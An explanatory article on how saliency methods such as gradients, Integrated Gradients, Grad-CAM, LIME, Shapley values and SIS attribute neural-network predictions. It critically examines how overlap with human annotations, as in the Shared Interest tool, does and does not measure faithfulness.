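# Evaluating saliency methods across neural network architectures and tasks

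## How saliency methods work and what it means to test them

A saliency method, also called a feature attribution method, scores how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction of a neural network. The part may be a pixel, a word or a single reading in a time series. The scores for one input form a saliency map, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap over the picture or text. Engineers use these maps to look for faults in a network, and doctors can use them to check which part of a scan a disease prediction is based on.

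Most of the evidence that saliency methods work comes from convolutional networks, an older design for recognising images, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues note in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026). People now apply the same methods to networks that process text, classify time series or predict a price. Whether the evidence applies to these networks depends partly on how each method computes its scores. Many methods do this by tracing a calculation backwards through the network.

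### Networks and their outputs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned numbers (the weights), adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input feature. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule from the last layer to the first, so the gradient follows the same route as the information, in reverse.

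A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of a few neighbouring pixels, and the results form a grid called a feature map, which keeps the layout of the image. Pooling layers shrink the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block, and the last layers turn what remains into the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes how the gradient passes backward from the output through these layers. A convolution applies the flipped filter to the gradient. A ReLU passes the gradient on only where the forward input was positive. A max-pooling layer sends it only to the position that held the maximum, and the rest of the block gets zero.

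A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, combining each new word or measurement with a hidden state, a vector that carries information from earlier steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the cell to keep, overwrite and pass on. If the prediction comes after the last of 50 words, the gradient for the first word passes back through all 50 steps and is multiplied by more factors at each one. Gates use functions that flatten out at both ends, so some of these factors can be close to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gave this as a reason to replace gradients with finite differences in recurrent networks.

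A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, fragments of words or square patches of an image) and processes them in parallel. In its attention layers, each token receives a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens, and the network computes new weights for each input. The original vision transformer adds a classification token, which collects information from the patches and is used to make the prediction. Because attention connects all the tokens, a gradient can pass between any two patches in a single layer, however far apart they are. Some later designs, such as the Swin Transformer, restrict attention to local windows, and Nishankar and colleagues warn that the edges of those windows can show up in the saliency map.

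A saliency method also depends on the network's output, because it needs a single number to explain. A classification network produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods normally explain the raw score of one class, since the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" falls. A regression network outputs a quantity such as a price or an age. The explanation then has to account for the size of that number, which requires something to compare it with. Many methods use a reference input, often called a baseline. This can be an "empty" input or a replacement value for a single feature, such as a black image, the average pixel value or a mask token.

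### Methods that use the network's gradient

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, whose score is $w^\top x + b$. The size of each weight there shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular input $x$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. The vanilla gradient method takes their size as the saliency score:

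$$s_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, the method keeps the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. It needs only one backward pass. A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the output a lot, which is a narrower claim than saying the pixel was important.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, $x_i \,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, each product is that feature's actual contribution to the score. But a feature whose value is zero always gets a saliency of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If the software codes black as 0, the map can never highlight the ball.

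Both methods fail where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero. The gradient thus gives no importance to the only input there is, although that input moved the output all the way from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

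$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, the integral is computed as a sum over 20 to 300 points. The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially desirable when people use the model's output as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. In the flat example above, with 0 as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives $x$ the full score of 1.

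SmoothGrad deals with a different problem, the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make the derivatives swing sharply. They therefore averaged the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{s}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

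SmoothGrad maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies changed them little. The survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, instead averages the absolute values of the gradients. The signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, but the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed network. Two studies that report results for "SmoothGrad" can therefore have computed different things.

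Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass. At every ReLU, it sets the returning signal to zero if the forward input was negative, as the ordinary gradient does, and also if the returning signal is negative. The resulting images are clean, but they no longer show a derivative of the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) that a method that discards negative signals can miss inputs that counted against the prediction.

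*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method that stops at the last convolutional layer and never goes back to the pixels. With $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map of that layer and $Z$ for the number of positions in it, the map is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the resulting coarse heatmap to the size of the image. The method needs a layer whose values correspond to positions in the image, which convolutional networks have by design. For vision transformers, Nishankar and colleagues arrange the final block's patch tokens back into a grid and treat it as a feature map.

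Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and hands it back layer by layer. A neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to a neuron with relevance 3, they receive relevance 2 and 1. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and other variants favour positive contributions. LRP is defined without derivatives, but in a ReLU network without bias terms the common variant gives the same result as gradient times input, so comparing the two on such a network in effect tests one method twice.

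LRP maps may also differ between two networks only because their internal wiring differs. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical saliency maps. Gradients meet this condition because the chain rule gives the same derivative through any intermediate steps. LRP and its relative DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, use finite steps, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless credit both methods with the property under standard rules, though for LRP only in certain families of architecture. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats both as lacking it, and this is the safer view because Sundararajan and colleagues supply a concrete counterexample.

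### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

Model-agnostic methods alter the input, run the network again and record how the output changes. They work on any architecture, and on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a web service.

Occlusion is the simplest of them. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers one patch of an image at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. The score of a patch is $f(x) - f(x_{\text{without patch}})$. For text, the patch can be a single word.

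LIME switches random groups of features off, collects the network's outputs for these altered inputs, and fits a small linear model to them. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey it minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z$ is a list of ones and zeros for the features left on and off, $x_z$ is the altered input, $g$ is the linear model, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The coefficients of $g$ are the saliency scores.

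Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the features are the players. Take the features in some order, switch them on one after another starting from the reference input, and note how much the output changes as each one arrives. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

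with $d$ features in the set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are on. An exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, so researchers sample some of the orders (Shapley value sampling). Even that is expensive for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and a single order then takes 10,000 runs of the network. Occlusion of one feature amounts to a single term of the formula, the one in which the feature arrives last.

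In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for sufficient input subsets (SIS). Each is a smallest set of features that keeps the output at or above a threshold $\tau$ when average values replace all other features. Checking every possible set is infeasible, so the procedure works backwards. It masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the output least, until all are masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the output reaches $\tau$ again, and the restored features form the first subset. The procedure sets that subset aside and repeats the search on the remaining features until they can no longer bring the output to $\tau$. A document may thus yield several separate subsets, each sufficient on its own, or none if the average input already reaches the threshold.

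The other methods return continuous scores, so extracting a set of salient features from them requires choosing a threshold or some other cut-off, a step called discretisation. SIS has its cut-off built in. The number of network runs it needs grows with the square of the number of features. Finding one subset takes about 20,000 runs for a 200-word review and would take about 1.26 billion for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

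| Method | Access it needs | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients, gradient times input | Derivatives with respect to the input | One backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | The same derivatives, and a reference input | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| SmoothGrad | The same derivatives | About 50 backward passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Control over the backward pass at each ReLU | One backward pass |
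| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at the last convolutional layer | One backward pass, part of the way |
| LRP | Weights and activations of every layer | One backward pass with special rules |
| Occlusion | Outputs, and a replacement value | One run per patch |
| LIME | Outputs, and a replacement value | One run per altered input |
| Shapley value sampling | Outputs, and a reference input | About $d$ runs per sampled order |
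| SIS | Outputs, a replacement value and a threshold | About $p^2/2$ runs per subset of $p$ features |

### One small function, several answers

It would be natural to expect the gradient-based methods to agree among themselves and the model-agnostic ones likewise. A function of two inputs is enough to show otherwise:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

One ReLU can compute this function, and Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this kind to show a weakness that gradients share with perturbation methods. The case is like a review with two damning words, either of which would be enough for a negative verdict. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the reference input is (0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the reference, so the difference to explain is 1.

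At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well past the point where the function goes flat. Both derivatives are zero, so the vanilla gradient and gradient times input both give (0, 0). SmoothGrad with 10 or 20 percent noise rarely samples the sloping part, so its result is also practically zero.

Occlusion replaces $x_1$ with 0, which leaves the output at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$. By symmetry, replacing $x_2$ with 0 also leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion gives (0, 0).

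Integrated Gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both inputs equal $\alpha$ and the function is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that. Each input therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to 1, the difference between the function's values at the two endpoints.

Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. In the other order, the contributions are reversed. The averages are again (0.5, 0.5).

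The gradient and occlusion both give (0, 0), while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (0.5, 0.5), so gradient-based and model-agnostic methods can each produce either answer. The answers differ because the methods evaluate the function at different distances from the input. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change around (1, 1), and occlusion changes one feature at a time. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values cover the whole range from the reference to the input. LIME can fall in between. An unpenalised fit that weights all four on-off combinations equally gives (0.5, 0.5), and the scores shrink towards zero as the weighting favours combinations close to the original input. SIS, with a threshold of 1 and zeros as the replacement value, returns two subsets, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$, which shows that either input alone is enough.

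Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with the reference input (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because the smaller input determines the output. Shapley values attribute half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. None of these calculations contains a mistake, and inspecting the scores alone could not show which method is right.

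### Agreement with people and agreement with the model

Researchers therefore test the methods against two standards. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider relevant. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depends on. According to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, the two do not necessarily correlate.

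Suppose a classifier's training photographs show every boat on water and hardly anything else on water. The network can reach high accuracy by detecting water and ignoring hulls. A person then draws a box around the boat in a new photograph. This box is a human annotation, a record of what people marked as relevant, and the network never used it. If the network does rely on water, a faithful saliency method puts nearly all of its scores there, mostly outside the box. Its overlap score, which measures how far the salient features coincide with the annotated ones, is therefore very low. A method that traces the outline of the most prominent object gets an excellent overlap score on the same photograph, but it hides the network's reliance on water, which the engineers need to know about.

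Real networks sometimes classify an image by its background. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite a classifier that told wolves from husky dogs by the snow behind them. Context can also be legitimate evidence. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues found high scores on the leaf as well as the butterfly.

Much of the early evidence for saliency methods concerned plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and favoured maps that highlighted the object and left the background dark, a criterion that a faithful map of the boat classifier would fail. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps to draw boxes around objects and entered them in a localisation contest. Their error was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner. This is a respectable result for a network trained without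 boxes, and it shows that gradients often concentrate on the object, but not whether they correctly describe how the network uses it. Overlap with annotated features is evidence of faithfulness only when there is independent reason to believe that the network relies on those features.

Without such a reason, an odd-looking map could mean either that the network learned the wrong thing or that the map misrepresents a network that is fine. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a reassuring map is also ambiguous, since a bad explanation can make a flawed model look sound.

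The same review sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, but most tests of saliency maps fall into four kinds. Overlap tests compare a map with human annotation, and so measure plausibility. Researchers can also build a task in which only certain features can determine the answer, such as a time series with a signal planted at known moments. A network that solves the task must have used those features, so a good map should highlight them. Randomisation tests replace the learned weights with random numbers and check that the map changes. Removal tests take away the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. Results from any of these tests need a baseline, and random saliency, which assigns scores by chance, can provide one. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust removal tests, even though removal looks like the most direct test of faithfulness, because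 an image with pixels missing may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone.

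## Overlap with human annotation in image classification and review scoring

Overlap tests need only a saliency map and a human annotation, and they do not alter the input. Many image collections already come with boxes drawn around the objects, and some review collections mark the sentences about each topic, so researchers can run these tests on thousands of inputs with little extra work. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) presents a general tool based on this idea. Analysts usually look at heatmaps one at a time, which is slow and leads them to rely on a few hand-picked examples. The tool gives every input three overlap scores, so an analyst can sort a whole data set and start with the strangest cases. Boggust and colleagues tried it on convolutional networks that classify images and recurrent networks that rate beer reviews. They describe the scores as agnostic to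 architecture, input type and saliency method.

### Three overlap scores

Let $G$ be the set of features that people marked and $S$ the set of features that the saliency method selected. The three scores are

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \mathrm{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \mathrm{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Ground truth coverage (GTC), or recall, is the share of the annotated features that are salient. It falls when the saliency map misses part of the annotation. Saliency coverage (SC), or precision, is the share of the salient features that lie inside the annotation. It falls when the map includes features outside the annotation. Intersection over union (IoU) penalises both kinds of error. The term "ground truth" is unfortunate because it refers only to a human annotation.

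IoU follows from the two coverages:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{GTC}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SC}} - 1$$

IoU can never exceed the smaller of saliency coverage and ground truth coverage. If the annotated box surrounds a whole dog, a map that highlights only the dog's face has perfect saliency coverage but a low IoU.

All three scores need a definite set $S$, so they depend heavily on how the map is discretised. For an image divided into 100 cells, 40 of which lie inside the annotation, a loose threshold might select 60 cells, 36 of them inside. A strict threshold on the same map might select only 20, all inside.

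| Selection | Cells inside the annotation | GTC | SC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, 60 cells | 36 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 60 cells at random | 24 expected | 0.60 | 0.40 | about 0.32 |
| Strict threshold, 20 cells | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 cells at random | 8 expected | 0.20 | 0.40 | about 0.16 |

The loose threshold has a slightly higher IoU, but the strict threshold does much better relative to random saliency, with 2.5 times as many cells inside the annotation as chance would place there, compared with 1.5 times for the loose one. The strict selection could not have had a higher IoU, because its 20 cells can cover at most half of a 40-cell annotation.

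The random rows provide a baseline for interpreting the coverages. For a random map, expected ground truth coverage equals the fraction of the image that the threshold selects. A threshold that selects more of the image therefore raises this coverage for any map, including a useless one. Expected saliency coverage for a random map equals the fraction of the image that the annotation fills. If a bounding box fills 80 percent of a photograph, a random map has an expected saliency coverage of 0.80.

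### Eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues sorted inputs into eight patterns based on the scores and whether the prediction was correct. They identified the patterns by repeatedly sorting and inspecting examples, then checked that they also appeared in other data sets and models.

| Overlap | Correct prediction | Incorrect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
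| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |

In one sufficient subset example, the network recognised a tractor and LIME highlighted mainly the tyre. In a sufficient context example, it recognised a snowmobile and the salient region was a helmet, so it might fail on a snowmobile with no rider. In a context dependent example, it recognised a streetcar from the car and its tracks. Relying on the tracks looks more reasonable, although the network could still misclassify a streetcar in a depot.

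The patterns for wrong predictions often reveal faults in the labels. One confuser is a picture labelled "moped" that the network classified as "motor scooter", with the salient features on the vehicle. Another picture labelled "moped" is a distractor, because the network predicted "church" and a church is visible in the background. ImageNet, the photograph collection these examples come from, allows one label per picture even when the picture shows several objects. The insufficient subset example, a picture of two whippets in a shopping cart, has the same problem. Its label is "shopping cart", but the network predicted "whippet". In the context confusion example, a field beside a trailer truck seems to have led the network to predict "harvester".

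The definitions overlap. IoU cannot exceed ground truth coverage, so every input with high saliency coverage and very low ground truth coverage also has low IoU. The tractor could therefore count as either sufficient subset or sufficient context, unless the analyst gives one pattern priority. Boggust and colleagues advise choosing the boundaries between "high" and "low" from the distribution of scores for the method and threshold in use.

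In the 100-cell image, the choice of threshold changes the interpretation of the map, even though the network and its prediction stay the same. With the loose threshold, the map covers nearly all of the annotation and a good deal outside it, which suggests a context-dependent prediction. With the strict threshold, it covers half of the annotation and nothing outside it, which is a sufficient subset.

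Some thresholds make certain patterns impossible. For example, one threshold that Boggust and colleagues examine selects exactly as many features as people annotated. The two coverages then have the same denominator and must be equal, so an input cannot be high on one and low on the other, which rules out four of the eight patterns.

### The experiments on images

For ImageNet, Boggust and colleagues used photographs of dogs and vehicles that came with bounding boxes. The network was ResNet50, a standard convolutional network already trained to distinguish 1,000 classes. They divided each photograph into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and ran LIME on 1,000 altered copies. The five superpixels with the strongest positive effect on the predicted class formed the salient set. This rule is crude, as they acknowledge, because five patches may fill half of a simple picture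 but only a small corner of a busy one.

In the medical experiment, Boggust and colleagues trained a ResNet50 from scratch to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malignant and on benign lesions, was 0.822 on the validation images. They again used LIME, with the same settings, to find the salient set, and used an outline of the lesion as the annotation.

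In a different kind of experiment, the user draws the annotation. A tool then computes a vanilla gradient map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, keeps the pixels whose absolute gradient is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and returns the classes whose maps best match the drawing. On a photograph of an otterhound with a person, marking the dog's face and body returned three dog breeds, but not the otterhound. Marking the person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". The best matches for the hand included "cleaver" and "space bar", and those for the stone wall included "cliff".

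These results suggest that the network has some information about secondary objects and backgrounds. But they come from one photograph, and the best match among 1,000 maps will often look meaningful. The tool also finds a best match for any region, whether or not that region affects the network's prediction.

### The experiments on beer reviews

The text experiments use reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where reviewers rate aspects such as aroma and appearance separately. Annotators marked the sentences about each aspect. Carter and colleagues had trained a separate LSTM to predict the rating for each aspect, and Boggust and colleagues reused these recurrent networks, along with the Integrated Gradients scores and sufficient input subsets (SIS) from the same work.

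The LSTM receives each word as a list of 100 numbers, and Integrated Gradients scores each number separately. To get one score per word, Carter and colleagues used the average word as the reference input and added up the absolute values of the 100 scores. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so a word that pushed the rating down can rank as high as one that pushed it up, although Boggust and colleagues describe the selected words as positively correlated with the prediction.

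For both methods, the salient set contains just enough words for the network to reach its decision without the rest of the review. SIS builds this requirement into its search, while for Integrated Gradients the procedure adds words in descending order of score until there are enough. In the original study, the selected words from a positive review must produce a predicted rating of at least 0.85 on their own. Boggust and colleagues call this cut-off 85 percent confidence, but the networks output only a rating, with no separate confidence. If the network rates the full review at 0.95, words that produce a rating of only 0.85 still count as sufficient.

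The eight patterns also require every prediction to be correct or incorrect, but a predicted number is rarely simply one or the other. The ratings run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, representing zero to five stars in half-star steps. Boggust and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within 0.05 of the reviewer's rating, and they call this tolerance a half-star. But a half-star is 0.1 on their scale, so the tolerance is a quarter of a star in each direction. They may have meant the full width of the window, which is 0.1. The rule is sensible because it amounts to rounding the prediction to the nearest half-star and checking whether it matches the reviewer's rating.

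The difference between the rule's actual tolerance and a true half-star still affects the results. Suppose a reviewer gave 0.8, the network predicted 0.87, and the salient words closely match the marked sentence. The actual rule counts the prediction as wrong and the review as a confuser, but with a true half-star tolerance the review would be human aligned. The rule also ignores the size of an error, so predictions of 0.87 and 0.20 are equally wrong for this review. Tests designed for regression don't need to sort predictions into right and wrong.

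The patterns look much the same in text as in images. In one sufficient context review, the network predicted the aroma rating correctly, and the salient words included "zilch", which the reviewer wrote about the taste. Reviewers who dislike a beer's taste tend to dislike its aroma too, and the network may have learned to use that correlation. In a distractor review, the sentence about aroma was positive, but the salient words were "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" from elsewhere, and the network predicted a low rating.

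SIS and Integrated Gradients usually produce sets of different sizes, which alone changes their overlap scores. When Carter and colleagues limited Integrated Gradients, LIME and single-word masking to as many words as SIS used, the selected words often produced a rating far below 0.85. When they let these methods add words until the rating reached 0.85, the sets became significantly longer. This comparison favors SIS because it searches for sets that meet exactly this criterion. Its small sets also limit its overlap score. If SIS selects three words and the annotated sentence has twenty, ground truth coverage cannot exceed 0.15, however well the three words describe what the network used.

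### Do the scores work for any network, data and method?

The scores are agnostic in the sense that the three formulas take two sets as input, which may come from any network. The main experiments cannot establish the stronger claim that a given score means the same thing for different networks, data or methods.

| Experiment | Network | Output | Annotation | Method and cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
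| ImageNet patterns | Convolutional | Class | Bounding box | LIME, five superpixels |
| ImageNet probing | Convolutional | Class | Region drawn by user | Vanilla gradients, one standard deviation above the mean |
| Melanoma | Convolutional | Class | Outline of lesion | LIME, five superpixels |
| Beer aroma | Recurrent | Rating | Marked sentences | Integrated Gradients, words added until sufficient |
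| Beer appearance | Recurrent | Rating | Marked sentences | SIS |

The experiments use convolutional networks only to classify images and recurrent networks only to predict ratings from text. The saliency methods also differ between the two settings. If the scores behaved differently on beer reviews, nobody could tell whether the cause was the architecture, the text input, the rating task or the saliency method. The experiments are still useful because they show that analysts can find all eight patterns in two quite different settings.

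The appendix to *Shared Interest* compares seven saliency methods on vehicle photographs only: vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values. The paper's eight patterns appeared with a range of methods, but the distributions of scores differed. Methods that highlight connected regions, such as Grad-CAM, often scored higher than methods that highlight scattered pixels, such as vanilla gradients. A bounding box is a connected region, so the higher scores may reflect the shape of the maps more than their quality.

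The same appendix varies the threshold from the mean to two standard deviations above it, and from the top 5 to the top 75 percent of values. As in the 100-cell example, stricter thresholds raised saliency coverage and lowered the other two scores. Boggust and colleagues conclude that scores are comparable only within one saliency method and one discretisation. This fits poorly with their statement in the main text that the tool is robust to the choice of discretisation. Each pattern still has examples when the threshold changes, but the scores change and a particular image may fall into a different pattern.

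Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, ran the kind of crossed experiment that the original lacked. They took four image classifiers, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and EfficientNet B6) and two transformers (Swin and CaiT), and applied two saliency methods to each. One method was Grad-CAM. The other was XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions instead of single pixels. All eight combinations used the same 100 ImageNet photographs, with masks of the areas that participants in an earlier study had considered relevant. The mean IoU was:

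| Method | ResNet-101 | EfficientNet B6 | Swin | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.216 | 0.189 | 0.264 | 0.101 |
| XRAI | 0.197 | 0.221 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

With XRAI, both convolutional networks score more than twice as high as either transformer. With Grad-CAM, the Swin transformer has the highest score and CaiT the lowest. Morrison and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the XRAI result, but in their figures the convolutional networks still have the higher average Grad-CAM score, at 0.203 compared with 0.183 for the transformers. The overlap score depends on both the network and the saliency method. Testing Swin only with XRAI would suggest that it does not use what people look at, even though it ranks first with Grad-CAM.

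Morrison and colleagues also conclude that Grad-CAM matches human annotations more closely than XRAI does, with averages of 0.192 and 0.145. The appendix to *Shared Interest* warns against comparing methods, and Morrison and colleagues do not state how they turned the maps into sets. They limit the conclusion to the layers they chose for Grad-CAM, which is sensible for transformers.

A larger experiment suggests that overlap scores also depend strongly on the data. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) computed mean IoU for six saliency methods on eight annotated image collections, using two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. With ResNet-18, the six methods scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on everyday objects, and between 0.06 and 0.12 on scans of pancreatic tumours. Tumours usually fill a small part of a scan, so even chance overlap would be much lower there, and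 the gap is weak evidence that the maps became less accurate.

With the same data and method, ResNet-18 had a higher IoU than VGG-19 in 46 of 48 comparisons. So changing the network can shift scores quite consistently, even between two convolutional designs. Zhang and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, but only with its attention weights as the saliency map. Its IoU on photographs of pets was 0.31, compared with at most 0.19 for ResNet-18, but on photographs of human actions it was lower than with any of the six methods. Because the network and the method changed together, neither difference is much evidence about transformers.

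Their recommendation of Grad-CAM for the two collections of medical scans deserves some caution, because Grad-CAM has the lowest IoU of the six methods on both collections, with either network, in their results table.

### Two people try the tool

Boggust and colleagues ran two sessions, each with one participant, to test whether the scores help people. In the first, a dermatologist spent 30 minutes exploring the melanoma classifier. The researchers showed examples of each pattern and asked open-ended questions, and the dermatologist chose what to look at next.

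The human aligned examples at first impressed the dermatologist ("obviously it does a pretty good job"). The context dependent examples, where LIME highlighted the lesion and some surrounding skin, were interesting because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge, so the network might be able to detect changes that doctors miss. But in many of the sufficient context and distractor images, the salient features were distant skin or artefacts in the photograph. Some artefacts occurred only in pictures of benign lesions, so a network could use them as a shortcut that would fail in a clinic. The dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model."

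That seems a reasonable decision, and it depended partly on the number of such images, since one odd heatmap would have been easy to dismiss. But the study had no comparison group, so it is only a guess that a random selection of images might have missed the problem. Salient skin outside the lesion also led to opposite reactions, first curiosity and later distrust. The overlap scores did not show which reaction was right, so the dermatologist had to judge from medical knowledge.

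The second participant was one of the researchers who had developed SIS. In 45 minutes, the researcher examined reviews with ratings for appearance and found that most had high saliency coverage, meaning that the SIS words lay almost entirely inside the marked sentences. The SIS team had calculated an equivalent number in their own work. Using the tool, the researcher also found things the original analysis had missed. Some correct predictions rested on the single word "beautiful", which is positive but hardly specific to appearance, and some reviews with no overlap had incomplete or wrong annotations.

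Someone who developed a method has expertise in it but is not a neutral judge of it. The researcher said the selected words would "ideally" fall inside the annotation, which assumes that the network learned the right words. The discovery of the bad annotations is more persuasive because anyone can check it by reading the reviews. The two sessions show that a doctor and an engineer could each find something useful quickly, but not how often others would, or whether decisions based on the scores are better than decisions made without them.

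### Why overlap leaves faithfulness open

Boggust and colleagues do not claim to test saliency methods. They call faithfulness an "orthogonal" issue because even a perfectly accurate method would explain one input at a time, leaving analysts with just as many heatmaps to review. In discussing limitations, they add that if a map misrepresents the network, the overlap scores will too.

This is a fair defence of the tool's purpose, but the names of the patterns imply claims about the network. Labelling a case "sufficient context" implies that the background was enough for a correct answer, and labelling it "distractor" implies that something irrelevant caused an error. LIME with five superpixels does not check either claim. An analyst who finds a snowmobile in the sufficient context group knows only that the method highlighted the helmet. To find out whether the helmet is enough, the analyst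 would have to run the network on the helmet alone, which is the kind of check that SIS performs for text.

Carter and colleagues checked the annotations themselves in this way. For reviews with a high aroma rating, they kept only the sentences that people had marked, replaced all other words with the average word, and measured how much the LSTM's prediction changed. If the LSTM had relied on the same sentences as people, its prediction would have stayed about the same. The size of the change varied widely, and the prediction was often not preserved. For many of these reviews, then, an explanation that matched the human annotation perfectly would have been wrong about which sentences the LSTM relied on.

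SIS overlapped more with the human annotation when the marked sentences preserved the network's prediction, with a correlation of 0.49. A faithful method should behave roughly this way, because its overlap with the annotation should rise and fall with how much the network relies on what people marked. However, this is not an independent test of SIS, because both calculations replace missing words with the same average word, and an LSTM may respond strangely to text made mostly of that word.

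In the same study, Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the beer reviews and applied SIS to it, making this one of the few comparisons that change only the architecture. The two networks performed about equally well, but the words that sufficed for one were typically insufficient for the other. The convolutional network often needed only a general compliment such as "delicious" or "very nice", while the LSTM more often depended on combinations such as "aroma" with "complex". If a convolutional network responds to any compliment, its score will sometimes depend on one from a sentence about taste. A faithful map of that network would overlap less with the sentences on aroma, as with the boat classifier.

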